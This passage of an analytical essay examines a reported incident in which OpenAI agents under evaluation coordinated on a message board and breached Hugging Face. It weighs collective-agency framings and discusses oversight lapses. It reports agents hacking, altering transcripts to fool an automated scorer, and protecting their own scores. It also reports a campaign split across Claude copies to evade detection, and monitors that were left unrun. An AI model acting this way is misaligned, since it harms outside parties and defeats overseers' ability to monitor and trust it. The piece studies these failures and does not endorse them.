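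In *The perceived intentionality of groups* (1999), Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres replaced each moving shape with a cluster of small shapes that moved together. People attributed intentions to the clusters too. In *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010), Gao, McCarthy and Scholl showed viewers darts that always pointed towards a moving disc but moved at random, neither following the disc nor responding to each other. Viewers had a strong impression that the darts were hunting the disc as a pack, and when viewers controlled the disc themselves, they steered it away from such darts.

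The agents on the board also pushed in the same direction, since nearly all of them cared about the same scorer. The comparison is limited because the agents did exchange messages and divide up work. But it is still a reason to discount the impression that the group had a single purpose until someone has compared that description with a rival one.

PHASEONE10841 seems to have made a similar mistake. When replies began to arrive, it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were a collective. It apparently didn't realise that its own message had prompted the replies.

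Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* says the agents stopped acting as individuals and formed a "hive mind" in which each worked for the common good. This one-agent description fits poorly with the refusals and with the agents that protected their own scores. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes an organisation with a "new boss", which fits the evidence better but makes the successor sound more powerful than it was.

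In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, the psychologist Michael Morris (2026) calls the group a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, according to Morris, while members of a tribe share norms and institutions. The holds, vetoes and signatures support the comparison to a tribe. Morris also claims that the agents rewrote the record to manage how others would judge them, as human communities do. But in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that tried to alter their transcripts did so to fool the automated scorer, not people.

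### More than a sum and less than a corporation

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) describes the group as a whole more carefully. He distinguishes the message board, which stores text, from "the Board", a social order that emerged as agents used it. Nobody designed the Board, and it survived the loss of individual agents. Its members had different roles and treated its rules as reasons to act. He concludes that these features establish "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

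His main idea is a loop in which agents create a rule through many small exchanges, and later agents encounter it as already in force. For example, some agents began using HOLD to manage shared work, and others waited because they saw a HOLD. To explain why an agent waited, we have to know what other agents had written as well as its original task.

Grinbaum does not think this makes the Board a person. List and Pettit expect a group agent to have a way of keeping its judgments consistent, and the Board lacked one because its members changed, its boundaries were unclear and it had no single procedure for making decisions. He compares it to a queue or a market, both of which constrain the people who create them.

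So his account is compatible with a component-level description, provided that the description includes the messages and the rules. His account would add a prediction if the collective's name itself influenced the agents. An experimenter could test this by sending agents the same request, sometimes as one agent's suggestion and sometimes as the group's settled rule. If agents complied more often when it was presented as a rule, a forecaster would need to know what they believed about the group as well as who had written to them.

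Grinbaum also explains why people retell the story with a single protagonist. A long series of small exchanges is hard to follow, so people may turn one of them into the moment when the agents became one. In an ancient Jewish text, two hundred angels become one band of conspirators by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. The agents' records contain no such founding act. The first message on the main board was a request for help, and some agents were already using a smaller board.

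### The costs of both errors

Grinbaum argues that blaming a single culprit can draw attention away from the people who built and supervised the system. Critics raised the same point when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described successive groups of agents as "civilizations", saying this language took the focus off OpenAI's responsibility and its weak security. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that OpenAI should be held accountable but defends the metaphor as a way to help non-experts understand the danger.

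The critics have a strong case on responsibility. OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these evaluations, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An account of what the swarm wanted leaves out OpenAI's decision not to run those monitors. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher who did not work on the investigation, told Gizmodo that people see the incident too much as a display of AI capabilities and too little as a failure to control AI.

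Over-attribution can also lead to the wrong remedy. Someone who thought PHASEONE10841's successor was the mastermind might expect to stop the group by stopping that agent, but other agents sent about 90 per cent of the assignments. OpenAI's planned changes include rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions. These changes address the agents' circumstances and how they relate to each other, and they make sense whether or not the group had a goal of its own.

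The opposite error is to treat each agent's behaviour as an isolated case. An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on June 27, which staff traced to agents using an improvised board before deciding that the evaluation did not need to stop. When OpenAI erased the board in early July, the people leading that response did not understand how much the agents had been communicating.

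One agent's transcript may show only a question, a reply or a file. The investigators had about 285 transcripts on their second visit and were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They could reconstruct the large projects only after OpenAI gave them about 1,200 transcripts, which let them match message writers with readers.

In other cases, the separate records may look innocent. Anderson describes a hacking group that divided a cyber campaign among copies of Anthropic's model Claude so that each copy's task seemed harmless. But many of the agents on OpenAI's board wrote openly in their reasoning about the other agents and the attack, and part of the failure was that nobody was reading this reasoning.

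The two errors call for different standards of evidence. Suppose that pausing a test loses one day of work and that missing a serious attack does as much harm as losing 200 days. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 0.5 per cent and the pause would prevent it, even if nobody believes that the agents form a hive mind. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That may be long enough to decide whether to pause a test, but the investigators needed three visits to learn that PHASEONE was an agent.
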